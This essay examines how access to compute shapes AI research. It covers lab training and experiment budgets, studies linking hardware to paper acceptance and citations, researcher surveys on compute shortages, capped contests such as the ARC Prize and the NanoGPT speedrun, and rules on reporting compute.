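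The best free models that run on a single consumer GPU are a year or less behind the leading models on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A small group can therefore match last year's best performance on those measures without training a model.

It benefits as a customer, though not necessarily as a competitor. Both models in the GPQA example came from OpenAI, which had the staff, data and earlier models needed to make the cheaper one. The falling price is what customers pay for a score from a company that already knows how to produce it.

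### Why the top score stays expensive

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if we distinguish reaching a given score from reaching the highest score.

The simple logarithmic formula can include efficiency as well as compute:

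$$s = a + b \log_{10}(A\,C)$$

$C$ is again the training compute, and $A$ is the efficiency of the best known algorithms. A sixfold gain in $A$ has the same effect on the score as six times the compute. But if two groups use the same algorithms, the one with a hundred times the compute leads by $2b$ points, whatever the value of $A$.

Better efficiency and a larger budget both shorten the time the smaller group needs to reach a given score. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and the smaller group's budget stays the same, it matches the larger group's current score after about 2.6 years. If its budget also triples each year, it takes about 1.6 years. By then the larger group will have a higher score, unless both are close to 100% and the benchmark no longer separates them.

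The formula assumes that everyone has the same algorithms. If the large group keeps its best algorithms secret, or if those algorithms work better at larger scale, its lead is more than $2b$. If a small group finds an algorithm the others lack, its disadvantage shrinks. When algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a secret that lasts 12 months is worth six times the compute. McCandlish said Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, which would explain how it could reach the frontier with less compute than outsiders assumed.

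Competition between the leading companies is close. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, while the frontier advanced by about 0.55 units a year. The tenth-best model was therefore about four months behind the best. These companies also have different amounts of compute, so moderate differences in budget do not decide the order among them. A university, however, lacks the resources to compete with them at all.

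It could not afford even the cheaper training runs. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this speed, $10^{26}$ operations would take about 70 million GPU-hours, or about $170 million at the $2.50 an hour implied by the cost of The Well. Most Claude models used no more than McCandlish's limit of $10^{26}$ operations, and some used much less, but even a tenth of it would cost about $17 million.

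### Compute for experiments

The final training run is only a small part of what a company spends. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Ten training runs at $170 million each would be about a sixth of that quarter's total. The rest presumably pays for serving customers and experiments.

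*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an outside researcher, You, who estimated that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments. The estimate covers only one company in one year.

The most detailed measurement comes from Kyutai, a smaller, privately funded French laboratory. Kyutai spent nine months building Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter model that holds spoken conversations, and gave researchers its logs of 3,534 training runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) divides the compute by purpose.

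| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Design and hyperparameter tuning | 71% |
| Debugging and failed runs | almost 14% |
| Tests of design choices and of safety, for the paper and release | 11% |
| Final training | less than 4% |

These shares leave out Helium, the text model that Kyutai built first and used as Moshi's starting point. Checking the models during training took about 10% of the compute, or over 35 GPU-years. The whole project therefore used about 350 GPU-years, of which the final runs took fewer than 14.

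The ratio of total compute to compute for the final training run depended on how new the work was. Helium, a fairly standard language model, used about 6.5 times as much compute in total as in its final training run. For the main Moshi model, which had few precedents, the ratio was about 40. Most experiments were small, and 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute. López-Rauhut and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other projects, but OpenAI's estimated tenfold ratio falls between those for Helium and Moshi.

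A group that copies a published method can skip much of this search. Training Moshi from Kyutai's finished recipe might take a twenty-fifth of the compute Kyutai used, if nothing went wrong. This helps smaller groups to follow, and it explains why a company might keep its methods secret. The databases record the compute in a model's final run, which can be far less than its developer used in total.

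A simple model gives an idea of what a shortage of experimental compute costs in research progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

With the same labour and a hundredth of the compute, a group would progress at about 13% of its rival's speed. It would need about 43 times as much labour to keep up. The formula uses assumed exponents and treats all research as one activity, whereas a small group can choose questions that need fewer experiments.

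*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) predicts that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. This works for ideas whose benefit shows up in small models, but less well for designs like Davidson's mixture of experts, which look barely worthwhile until someone tests them at large scale.

That paper estimates the compute behind published innovations from the experiments their inventors described, so it leaves out failed attempts and early exploration. Judging by the Moshi logs, these can account for most of the compute. More companies would have to release their records to show whether this is typical. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing training figures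 puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject had become too important to keep them secret.

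## Hardware, acceptance and citations in published papers

Most AI researchers never train a model that could top a leaderboard, but a shortage of compute could also make it harder for them to get their papers accepted at conferences and cited. Two large studies have compared the hardware that papers report with how well those papers did.

### Accepted and rejected papers

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, started with 34,828 papers that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. A keyword search found 5,889 on foundation models, large models such as GPT or Llama that are pretrained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o mini to extract hardware details from each paper's text. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

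Among accepted papers that gave a GPU count, the median was four. The mean was 46 because a few papers used very large clusters. Papers about pretraining used significantly more GPUs than the others, but they made up only 13% of the total.

Academics also led far more of this research than companies did. Hao and colleagues assigned each paper to its senior author's institution and counted 4,851 papers from academia and 1,425 from industry. By contrast, universities working alone built one of the 95 models from 2025 that were listed as notable. Google and Microsoft still each led more papers than any university.

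Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes its rejected papers, which are needed to test whether hardware helps a paper get accepted. Hao and colleagues collected 751 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers on foundation models, then dropped 123 that another of the conferences had accepted. On average, the rejected papers had used fewer GPUs and less total processing power than the accepted ones, and had smaller teams. But the two distributions were very similar, so a paper's hardware would be a poor predictor of whether it was accepted. The comparison may also rest on few papers, because only about one in six in the whole collection gave a number of GPUs. At that rate, only about 100 of the rejected papers would have done so.

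Hao and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that computing power correlated with citations and national funding, but not strongly with whether the authors worked in academia or industry. They do not mention acceptance there. In the introduction, they link GPU access to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, although their data included rejected papers from only one. In the conclusion, they write that GPU power brings a "higher likelihood of publishing in top venues". Their data show only a slight average difference at one conference, which could have many causes.

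Some conferences try to limit the effect of hardware on acceptance. COLM, a conference on language models, asks reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large-scale compute, and to take a chance on small-scale results that might not hold at larger scale. ICLR's reviewer guide has no such instruction, so hardware may affect acceptance less at COLM than at ICLR. Outsiders cannot check this because COLM does not publish its rejections.

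### Ten times the hardware

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied citations in more detail. They collected 13,921 papers from the three main language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 and extracted the hardware from each with a language model, which they tested against 400 papers that people had read. They measured a paper's hardware by its largest reported set-up:

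$$\text{capability}_i = \max_{g}\,(n_{i,g} \times p_g)$$

Here $n_{i,g}$ is the number of GPUs of type $g$ in paper $i$, and $p_g$ is the top speed of one such GPU in trillions of operations a second. An Nvidia A100, the most common type since 2023, has a top speed of about 310. The median paper's capability rose from 91 in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, which is equivalent to about four A100s. Most of the growth came from newer chips and from set-ups of three to eight GPUs. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers with a GPU count used nine or more.

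Papers with a company co-author reported about 85% more computing power than other papers from the same year, conference and topic. Besiroglu and colleagues found a wider gap in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, where teams with industry authors used hardware five times as powerful on average. A few huge clusters can greatly raise an average, but Chen and colleagues' method gives them less weight because it uses logarithms.

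Chen and colleagues then took the 20% of papers with the most capable hardware in each year from 2020 to 2023 and added up what those papers accounted for.

| Measure | Share belonging to the top fifth by hardware |
|---|---|
| Hardware capability | 84–90% |
| Citations | 27–32% |
| Paper awards | 20–33% |

The top fifth of papers by hardware received somewhat more than the 20% or so of citations expected if hardware and citations were unrelated. This was still far less than its share of the hardware. In this group, 14.5% of papers were among the most-cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the rest. The rest still produced more than 70% of the highly cited papers because there were four times as many of them.

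These comparisons mix papers on different topics from teams of different sizes. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, leaving out newer ones that had had little time to be cited. They ranked each paper by citations among papers on the same topic from the same year, then adjusted for conference, team size and number of organisations. Papers with ten times the hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). At that rate, a paper with a hundred times the hardware of one at the 50th percentile would rank at about the 57th.

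Adding hardware to the model explained an additional 0.42% of the variance in citations. Papers with the same hardware differ so much in citations that knowing the hardware barely improves a prediction. Hardware could still have a real effect, because many small influences on a noisy outcome explain similarly little of its variance.

The size of the effect depends on how one counts citations. With a different ranking, from the publication database OpenAlex, the rise was only 1.3 percentile points and could be due to chance. With raw citation counts, ten times the hardware was associated with 61% more expected citations. Raw counts give great weight to the few papers with hundreds of citations, so hardware may matter more for producing one of these than for producing an ordinary paper.

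Awards are harder to study because only 111 of 5,357 papers won one. Papers with ten times as much hardware were 0.86 percentage points more likely to win an award. That would be a large relative gain on a base rate of about 2%, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Well-known researchers tend to have more GPUs and to be cited more whatever they publish. When Chen and colleagues controlled for authors' earlier citations, their experience and their institutions' visibility, the rise fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points in the 2,077 papers with the necessary data. Reputation, as far as these measures capture it, therefore explains only a small part of the link.

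A paper's funding source may matter more than its hardware. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. The threefold gap between industry and other funding is wider than the 1.6-fold gap between papers with more and less hardware, although the two studies cover different papers and define "highly cited" differently. Besides GPUs, companies can offer authors a famous name and colleagues who will cite them. Gnewuch also found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another.

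### What the papers leave out

Both studies depend on what authors choose to report, and most papers don't describe their hardware in usable detail. GPT-4o mini found the number of GPUs in 16.5% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study and the type in 24%, but it missed some reported figures. When two researchers read the 312 surveyed papers, they found a GPU count in 172, while GPT-4o mini had found one in 116. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, about 25% of papers actually reported a GPU count.

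Chen and colleagues found both a hardware type and quantity in 38.5% of the papers they studied. The share rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Papers with industry authors were about as likely as others to report their hardware, so differences in openness are less likely to explain the 85% gap.

The GPU numbers given in papers are often too low. Hao and colleagues could compare the number in the text with the number the author gave in the survey for 140 papers. The survey number was higher for 65 papers (46%) and lower for 21 (15%). Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper, or had described only the set-up that ran most of their experiments.

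Even an accurate list of GPUs does not show how long they ran. Eight A100s might have run for an afternoon or half a year. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that reported GPUs and found that only 92 gave any indication of total use, such as running time or the number of runs. The compute used for tuning, which can far exceed that of the final run, is therefore almost entirely unmeasured. Random errors of this kind usually make a statistical link look weaker than it is, so total compute might predict citations better than the largest set-up does.

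Papers that use a model over the internet are a growing gap in the hardware data. A group that sends a million questions to GPT-4 relies on OpenAI's GPUs but has none of its own to report. Chen and colleagues left such papers out of their analysis rather than counting them as having zero hardware.

Chen and colleagues studied only accepted papers, which could also have made their estimate too low. Suppose reviewers accept a paper if its idea and experiments together are strong enough. A paper with few experiments then needs a better idea to get in. Accepted papers with modest hardware would therefore have better ideas on average, and they might earn as many citations as the rest even if hardware had helped the others get accepted.

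Ranking papers within a topic has a similar drawback. Papers on coding models and AI agents reported some of the most capable hardware, while papers on grammar and sentiment analysis generally reported less. If a group works on grammar because it cannot afford to work on agents, and agents attract more citations, the group loses those citations. Comparing grammar papers only with each other won't show that loss.

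The two studies show that a group with a handful of GPUs can publish at a leading conference and collect a fair number of citations. Neither recorded benchmark scores, so they don't show whether more computing power leads to higher scores, or whether reviewers prefer papers with top scores. Citation counts aren't a substitute for scores, because researchers may cite a paper for its dataset, its theory or its criticism of someone else's method, none of which requires a top score.

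### What researchers say limits them

Surveys can cover some of the work that never becomes a paper. Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 language-processing researchers in July 2021 for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Their co-authors included Schwartz, Strubell and Dodge, who wrote the 2019 critiques.

Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they had 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. Researchers at large companies tended to have more GPUs than the others, but the numbers also varied widely within each group, and the difference between industry and academia was not statistically significant.

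In the previous year, 57% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects because they lacked compute. 34% often or always felt that the community would have valued their work more, for instance by accepting a paper, with more compute. Reviewers had asked 30% for experiments they could not afford, and most of those respondents thought the request unjustified. This is the most direct evidence that money affects acceptance, but it comes from authors judging their own papers.

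A larger American survey seems to point the other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) later presented it at an academic conference in *Resource Democratization*. In 2022 the team received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 email addresses. Asked about their most significant project, 90% of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important to its success, against 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would hire people first, and about a fifth said they would buy compute.

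Academics in the survey spent less on compute than industry researchers but reported about the same number of GPU-hours on their most demanding project. GPU-hours don't account for a GPU's speed, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used slower hardware. Academics were also more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

The two surveys can be reconciled, because a shortage of compute can affect a project without being its biggest problem. Lee and colleagues asked whether a lack of compute had ever stopped an experiment, while Gelles and colleagues mostly asked how it compared with other shortages. In the survey by Gelles and colleagues, 76% of respondents had also revised a project at least sometimes in the previous two years because they lacked compute, but 43% had never turned down a project for this reason. One respondent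 complained that "papers are often rejected on the grounds of limited experiments".

Both surveys probably miss the people with the least access. Gelles and colleagues took most of their names from papers in leading journals and conferences, so a student who gave up for lack of GPUs would not be on the list. Lee and colleagues received no responses from Africa.

*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power for complex tasks, while the rest rely on limited free tools. It also reports that an African researcher may wait six days for a cycle of work that takes 30 minutes in a rich country. In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a junior developer describes missing a deadline because they had never worked with GPUs in a real project. Two private universities in Bangladesh had far more equipment than two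 leading public ones.

A more recent survey, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), asked 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 what computing power they could use. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, which matches the median in Hao and colleagues' papers. Most (85%) had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU to become free, and longer before conference deadlines. The sample is small, and some respondents came through social media, where dissatisfied people may be more likely to respond.

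Differences among universities were large. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. Public computing centres do not automatically reduce these differences. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the United States, were about 71% of the users of shared national computers between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Gelles and colleagues had warned of this, because the people who already use the most compute are the keenest to get more.

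However, wanting more GPUs does not necessarily mean a group is excluded. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, told Fortune (2026) that his own team's main complaint was wanting more of them. Asking researchers which experiments they had to drop is therefore a better way to study the compute divide than asking how satisfied they are.

### Working with less

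Academics in the CSET survey were not significantly more worried than industry researchers about future access to compute, which surprised the survey team. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two team members suggest that academics with little compute had already moved into fields that need less. One respondent described doing so on purpose ("I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things"), but others may have had less choice. The survey also predates ChatGPT, which drew many more researchers towards large language models.

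The most common way to adapt is to start from a model someone else trained. In Hao and colleagues' collection, about 85% of papers were about using finished models or training them further, and Meta's open Llama models were the most popular. Fine-tuning a model or analysing its mistakes may need only a few GPUs. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 76% of respondents said their work would benefit if developers released small versions of their models alongside the large ones.

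Besiroglu and colleagues point out that relying on companies' models is risky, because a company can stop publishing its best models to protect its commercial lead, and a popular free model can become a standard that discourages people from developing alternatives. A university group can study how Llama behaves but cannot easily find out how it would behave if it had been trained on different data.

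Khandelwal and colleagues tested how much pretraining academics could do themselves. They timed a few training steps for several models on different GPUs and calculated how long the full training would take. They also looked for the fastest combination of known techniques. Some of these speed up the arithmetic, for example by translating the model into code that suits the GPU. Others save memory, such as by storing fewer intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Saving memory normally slows training, but it can let a GPU process more examples at once, which sometimes made training faster overall.

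Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100 GPUs could train it in 18 days using special techniques to speed up training, or 41 days without them. The table gives their best times for Pythia models of different sizes on four GPUs of each type. The RTX 3090 is a consumer card, and the H100 is the successor to the A100.

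| Parameters | Four RTX 3090s, days | Four A100s, days | Four H100s, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 8 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 69 |

A group with four A100s could therefore train a billion-parameter model once. Five trials would take three months and fifty would take about two and a half years, so the group could not tune the model properly or repeat the training with enough random seeds to show that a small improvement was real. Its result would probably understate how well the method works. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would take almost six months to train on the same GPUs.

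Better equipment costs more but trains models faster. When Khandelwal and colleagues wrote, four H100s cost about $130,000 and would train Pythia-1B in eight days, while two RTX 3090s cost about $4,000 and would need 108 days. Buying was usually cheaper than renting. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

Some groups study efficiency itself. Nearly 90% of Lee and colleagues' respondents said they would consider submitting work to a separate conference track for efficient methods, and EMNLP, a language-processing conference, created one in 2022. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that academics working under tight limits have often developed ideas that later worked at larger scale. Small groups can also gain attention with work that needs little compute, such as a new dataset or an analysis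 of why existing models fail.

The field loses useful research when small groups avoid expensive experiments. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. Researchers first credited its success to its contrastive loss, the part of the training that pulls matching images and captions together. Controlled experiments showed that they had given the loss too much credit, but not until about three years after the model came out. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academic groups are well placed to run such tests, but that many do not try because they assume they cannot afford the pretraining.

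## Contests with fixed budgets and rules on reporting

Some contests give every entrant the same hardware and time. If compute largely decides who comes first, small groups should do better in these contests than on open leaderboards, and the winning methods should differ.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is a yearly contest on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Entrants submit code to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, which runs it without internet access. This rules out models such as GPT and Claude, which run only on their developers' servers. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) explains that for ARC-AGI-2 the code gets four Nvidia L4 GPUs for at most 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. The leaderboard during the contest uses half of the puzzles and the final ranking uses the other half, so luck on the first half doesn't carry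 over. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the winning entry of 2025 cost about $0.20 per puzzle, which comes to about $48 for a full run.

The table compares the winners with strong systems that ran without the cap.

| Contest | Winner under the cap | Score | Uncapped system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | OpenAI's o3 preview, high compute | 87.5% |
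| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.0% | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model | 91.3% | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs | 72.6% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100% |

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports the 2024 winner's score, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the 2026 winners' scores. The capped and uncapped systems were tested on different hidden puzzles, so a difference of a point or two means little.

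On ARC-AGI-2, the gap shrank from 30 points to less than 5 in a year. Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software scored 54% at about $31 per puzzle, 155 times the cost of NVARC's entry. Without that software, it scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle, only 7 points more than NVARC for four times the price.

ARC-AGI-3 has a tighter cap of nine hours on one GPU. GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores, one from the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies and one from an adapter that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. The adapter score is the fairer comparison because contest entrants also write their own software, and the capped winner scored 27 points below it. But ARC Prize paid about $26,000 to test the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the standard software, while renting one GPU for nine hours would probably cost a few tens of dollars.

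### Who won, and how

Small teams won every year, but not all of them came from small organisations. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. According to NVIDIA, NVARC consisted of two of its researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget. In 2026, 8,466 teams entered the two puzzle contests. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the team name Fields Model, won roughly $450,000 in all and also came second on ARC-AGI-3. Three other teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

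These results don't show what would happen if OpenAI or Google competed under the same cap. ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code and use only openly available models, so a company would have to release its best model publicly to use it in the contest. Small groups may be winning partly because the largest companies stay out. The cap and the publication rule have always applied together, so the results don't separate their effects.

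At first, the cap favoured different methods. The top entries of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, in which a small model trains again on each puzzle's examples before it answers, while the leading uncapped systems reasoned at length in words. By 2026 the two approaches had moved closer together. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.2% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard with a large reasoning model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another reviews their answers. Companies' coding agents work in much the same way.

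Much smaller systems also did well for their size. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard in 2026, well above the previous year's winning score. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that takes about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. The program solved 13.3% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and scored 31.5% in the contest when combined with NVARC's system. But Nguyen and Trinh found that NVARC's released model averaged 29.0% alone, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between identical runs, so some of the gain from combining the two could be luck.

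The ARC Prize also rewards ideas separately from scores. In 2025 the first prize for a paper was $50,000, twice the first prize for a score. The winning paper described a model with 7 million parameters that solved 8% of ARC-AGI-2, a third of NVARC's score.

### Races to a fixed score

Two other contests reverse the usual benchmark. They fix the score and the hardware, and rank entrants by how quickly they reach that score.

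AlgoPerf compares training algorithms, such as optimizers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, ran the first contest on machines with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs and announced the results in August 2024. Ten teams submitted 18 entries. Each algorithm had to train networks for several tasks, including image recognition and translation, to a target quality within a time limit.

The contest had two sets of rules. Under external tuning, an entrant supplied a range for each hyperparameter, and the organisers tried five settings from those ranges on each task and counted only the fastest. Under self-tuning, the algorithm had to choose its own settings during the timed run, but had three times as long to finish. Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, training about 28% faster than the baseline, a tuned variant of Adam. A version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule won under self-tuning,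 by a smaller margin.

Researchers at Meta led both winning entries, so a fixed budget does not guarantee that a small group wins. Under external tuning, a company can also run extra trials beforehand to narrow its search ranges, and these do not count towards the five official trials. Self-tuning reduces this advantage, but an algorithm's built-in defaults can still come from a long search. MLCommons tested the entries on variations of the tasks that entrants had not seen, which makes settings that suit only the known tasks less useful.

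The NanoGPT speedrun is less formal. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, set it up online in 2024, and anyone can enter. Contestants train a small language model on web text to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and publish the code behind each record. The starting recipe took 45 minutes, and by early 2025 the record was under three minutes. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the cost of one run fell from about $15 to $1.

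Muon, the optimizer that beat AdamW in the re-runs by Wen and colleagues, set a speedrun record in October 2024, before large companies began using it. The speedrun therefore helped at least one idea that took little compute to test come into wide use. But its records are weak evidence of how well most of the other tricks work on larger models.

### Twenty minutes or two hours

A cap might also change little because extra time would not have helped. The organisers of the AutoDL challenge tested this after their contest ended. Entrants' programs had to learn new classification tasks, from images to speech and text, with no human help. Each program had one Nvidia P100 GPU and 20 minutes per dataset. In *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019*, Liu, Pavao and colleagues (2022) ran the systems of three leading teams, and nine hybrids that mixed their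 parts, on six image and video datasets with a limit of two hours instead of 20 minutes.

On the accuracy scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Of the 72 combinations of system and dataset, only 13 changed by more than 0.05. Most of those came from one hybrid, whose tuning component chose settings by how well they had worked in a different team's system. This mismatch made its results erratic.

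This is good evidence that these systems had nearly finished learning within 20 minutes, but weaker evidence that compute does not matter. The entrants had built their systems for a 20-minute limit, and the contest rewarded early accuracy, so a program that needed an hour had little chance of reaching the top three. Liu and colleagues say the limit was too tight for neural architecture search. A change of 0.04 would also count as no change here, although it would be a wide lead on most leaderboards.

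### Compute spent before the clock starts

The main objection to capped contests is that they limit only the final run. A rich team can still try more ideas, generate more training data and start from a better model.

The AutoDL results support this. Seven of the nine leading teams used the public practice datasets to prepare their systems in advance, and most hyperparameters were fixed before the program ran on the contest's machines. When the winning team removed its pretrained networks and prepared settings, its scores dropped sharply. A team from Freiburg had enough compute to prepare on only eight datasets, and its hyperparameter search fitted those eight too closely. Without that search, its system tied with the overall winner on the contest's four image and video datasets. Four datasets are a small sample, but a shortage of development compute seems to have lowered the team's ranking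 in a contest where everyone had the same 20 minutes.

In the ARC Prize, most of the preparation also happens before the timed run. Nguyen and Trinh report that NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million samples made from puzzles, many of them synthetic. To fit Qwen3.8-Flash-Next onto the contest's GPUs, Frieder removed parts of the model, stored the rest at lower precision and retrained it to recover the lost accuracy. Frieder also trained a small helper model to speed up the main model's answers, and improved the main model by reinforcement learning on recordings of its own attempts.

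Nguyen and Trinh, who work at a university in Hanoi, used the same Qwen model as Frieder, on the same contest hardware and under the same cap, but scored 56.7%, about 30 points lower. The difference must come from the preparation and the software around the model. Compute probably explains some of it and engineering the rest, but the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

Their own experiments suggest that preparation is not always worth the computing time. They built 95,993 synthetic puzzles, which took 14 processors 56 hours, and found that training on them did not improve their best small model. Training on 1,920 real puzzles raised the average score by 2.8 points. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained more. Its score rose from 26.8% to 44.0% with some extra training and a better procedure for using the 12 hours, and most of the gain came from the procedure. ARC Prize had measured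 42.4% for the original model with no time limit.

Teams also make unequal numbers of attempts. Nguyen and Trinh made 189 scored runs, while the average team in 2026 made about 12 entries. If all these runs were repeats of one system that varied as much as NVARC's, the best of 189 would score about 2 points higher than the best of 12 by luck. The private puzzles remove that luck from the final ranking, but a team still keeps what it learns from testing 189 versions.

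Kaggle's machines did the scoring, so the Hanoi team probably did not pay for those runs, which would have cost about $9,000 at $48 each. The main benefit of a low cap for small groups is that every trial is cheap. One hundred speedrun attempts at three minutes each cost about $100, while a hundred attempts at training a leading language model would cost billions. A richer group can still run ten times as many trials, but each extra trial helps less, and more groups can afford to reach the point where another trial adds little.

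All the ARC Prize entries built on Qwen also rely on pretraining that Alibaba paid for. As open models improved, teams could reach higher scores under the same cap. Nguyen and Trinh's results rose from 33.1% with NVARC's older 4-billion-parameter model to 56.7% with the newest Qwen. Small groups benefit as long as companies keep releasing such models.

When winners publish their code, other teams can build on it without paying for all the development themselves, so a team that spends heavily in one year has a smaller lead in the next. NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 system, and Nguyen and Trinh built on NVARC, as did Case and Danger. ARC Prize also paid prizes in the middle of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs won the first one in June with a small open model that plays the games by writing Python, and the other teams had four more months to study its code.

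### What authors have to report

Reporting rules address the second step of the argument, that published scores seldom show how much the developers spent, but they do not limit spending. Dodge and colleagues drew up a reporting checklist in *Show Your Work* (2019). For every result, authors should describe their hardware and average running time, say how they split the data, give the validation score and link to their code. If they searched for hyperparameters, they should also give the ranges, the best settings, the number of trials, how they chose the settings, and the expected best score as the number of trials grows.

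They checked 50 papers from the EMNLP 2018 conference against the list. None reported everything, and the table shows how often each item appeared.

| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| How the data was split | 92% |
| At least some of the best hyperparameters | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation score | 24% |
| Hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Method of searching | 14% |
| Spread of scores | 10% |
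| Number of trials | 10% |
| Ranges searched | 8% |

Papers usually included enough detail to repeat the final run, but rarely enough to judge how much work led to it.

Dodge and colleagues contrast BERT's developers, who did not report their tuning budget, with a later team that extended BERT. The later team published the spread of its validation scores and said that it had taken the best of 20 or 100 random starts to match BERT's test results. A small group reading that paper knows roughly how many runs it would need to get a similar score.

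Conferences have since made some of this reporting routine. NeurIPS has required authors to fill in a checklist since 2019, and Dodge and colleagues based their own checklist on it. The NeurIPS checklist now includes a question on compute, covering the type of hardware, the running time, and whether the whole project used more compute than the experiments in the paper. Authors may answer "no" and explain why, so they don't have to disclose these details. Reporting has improved but is still incomplete. About half of the 2025 papers that Chen, Bao and colleagues studied gave the type and number of their GPUs, but few of those showed how long the GPUs ran.

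Filling in a reporting form takes a small group almost no work, because the numbers come from trials it has already run. The exception is the spread of scores, which a group with enough compute for only one run cannot report. If reviewers insist on it, the rule becomes another reason to reject papers from groups with little compute. Honest reporting is also risky, since reviewers who learn that a team ran five trials may ask for fifty. Large companies face a different risk, because details of their searches may help their rivals.

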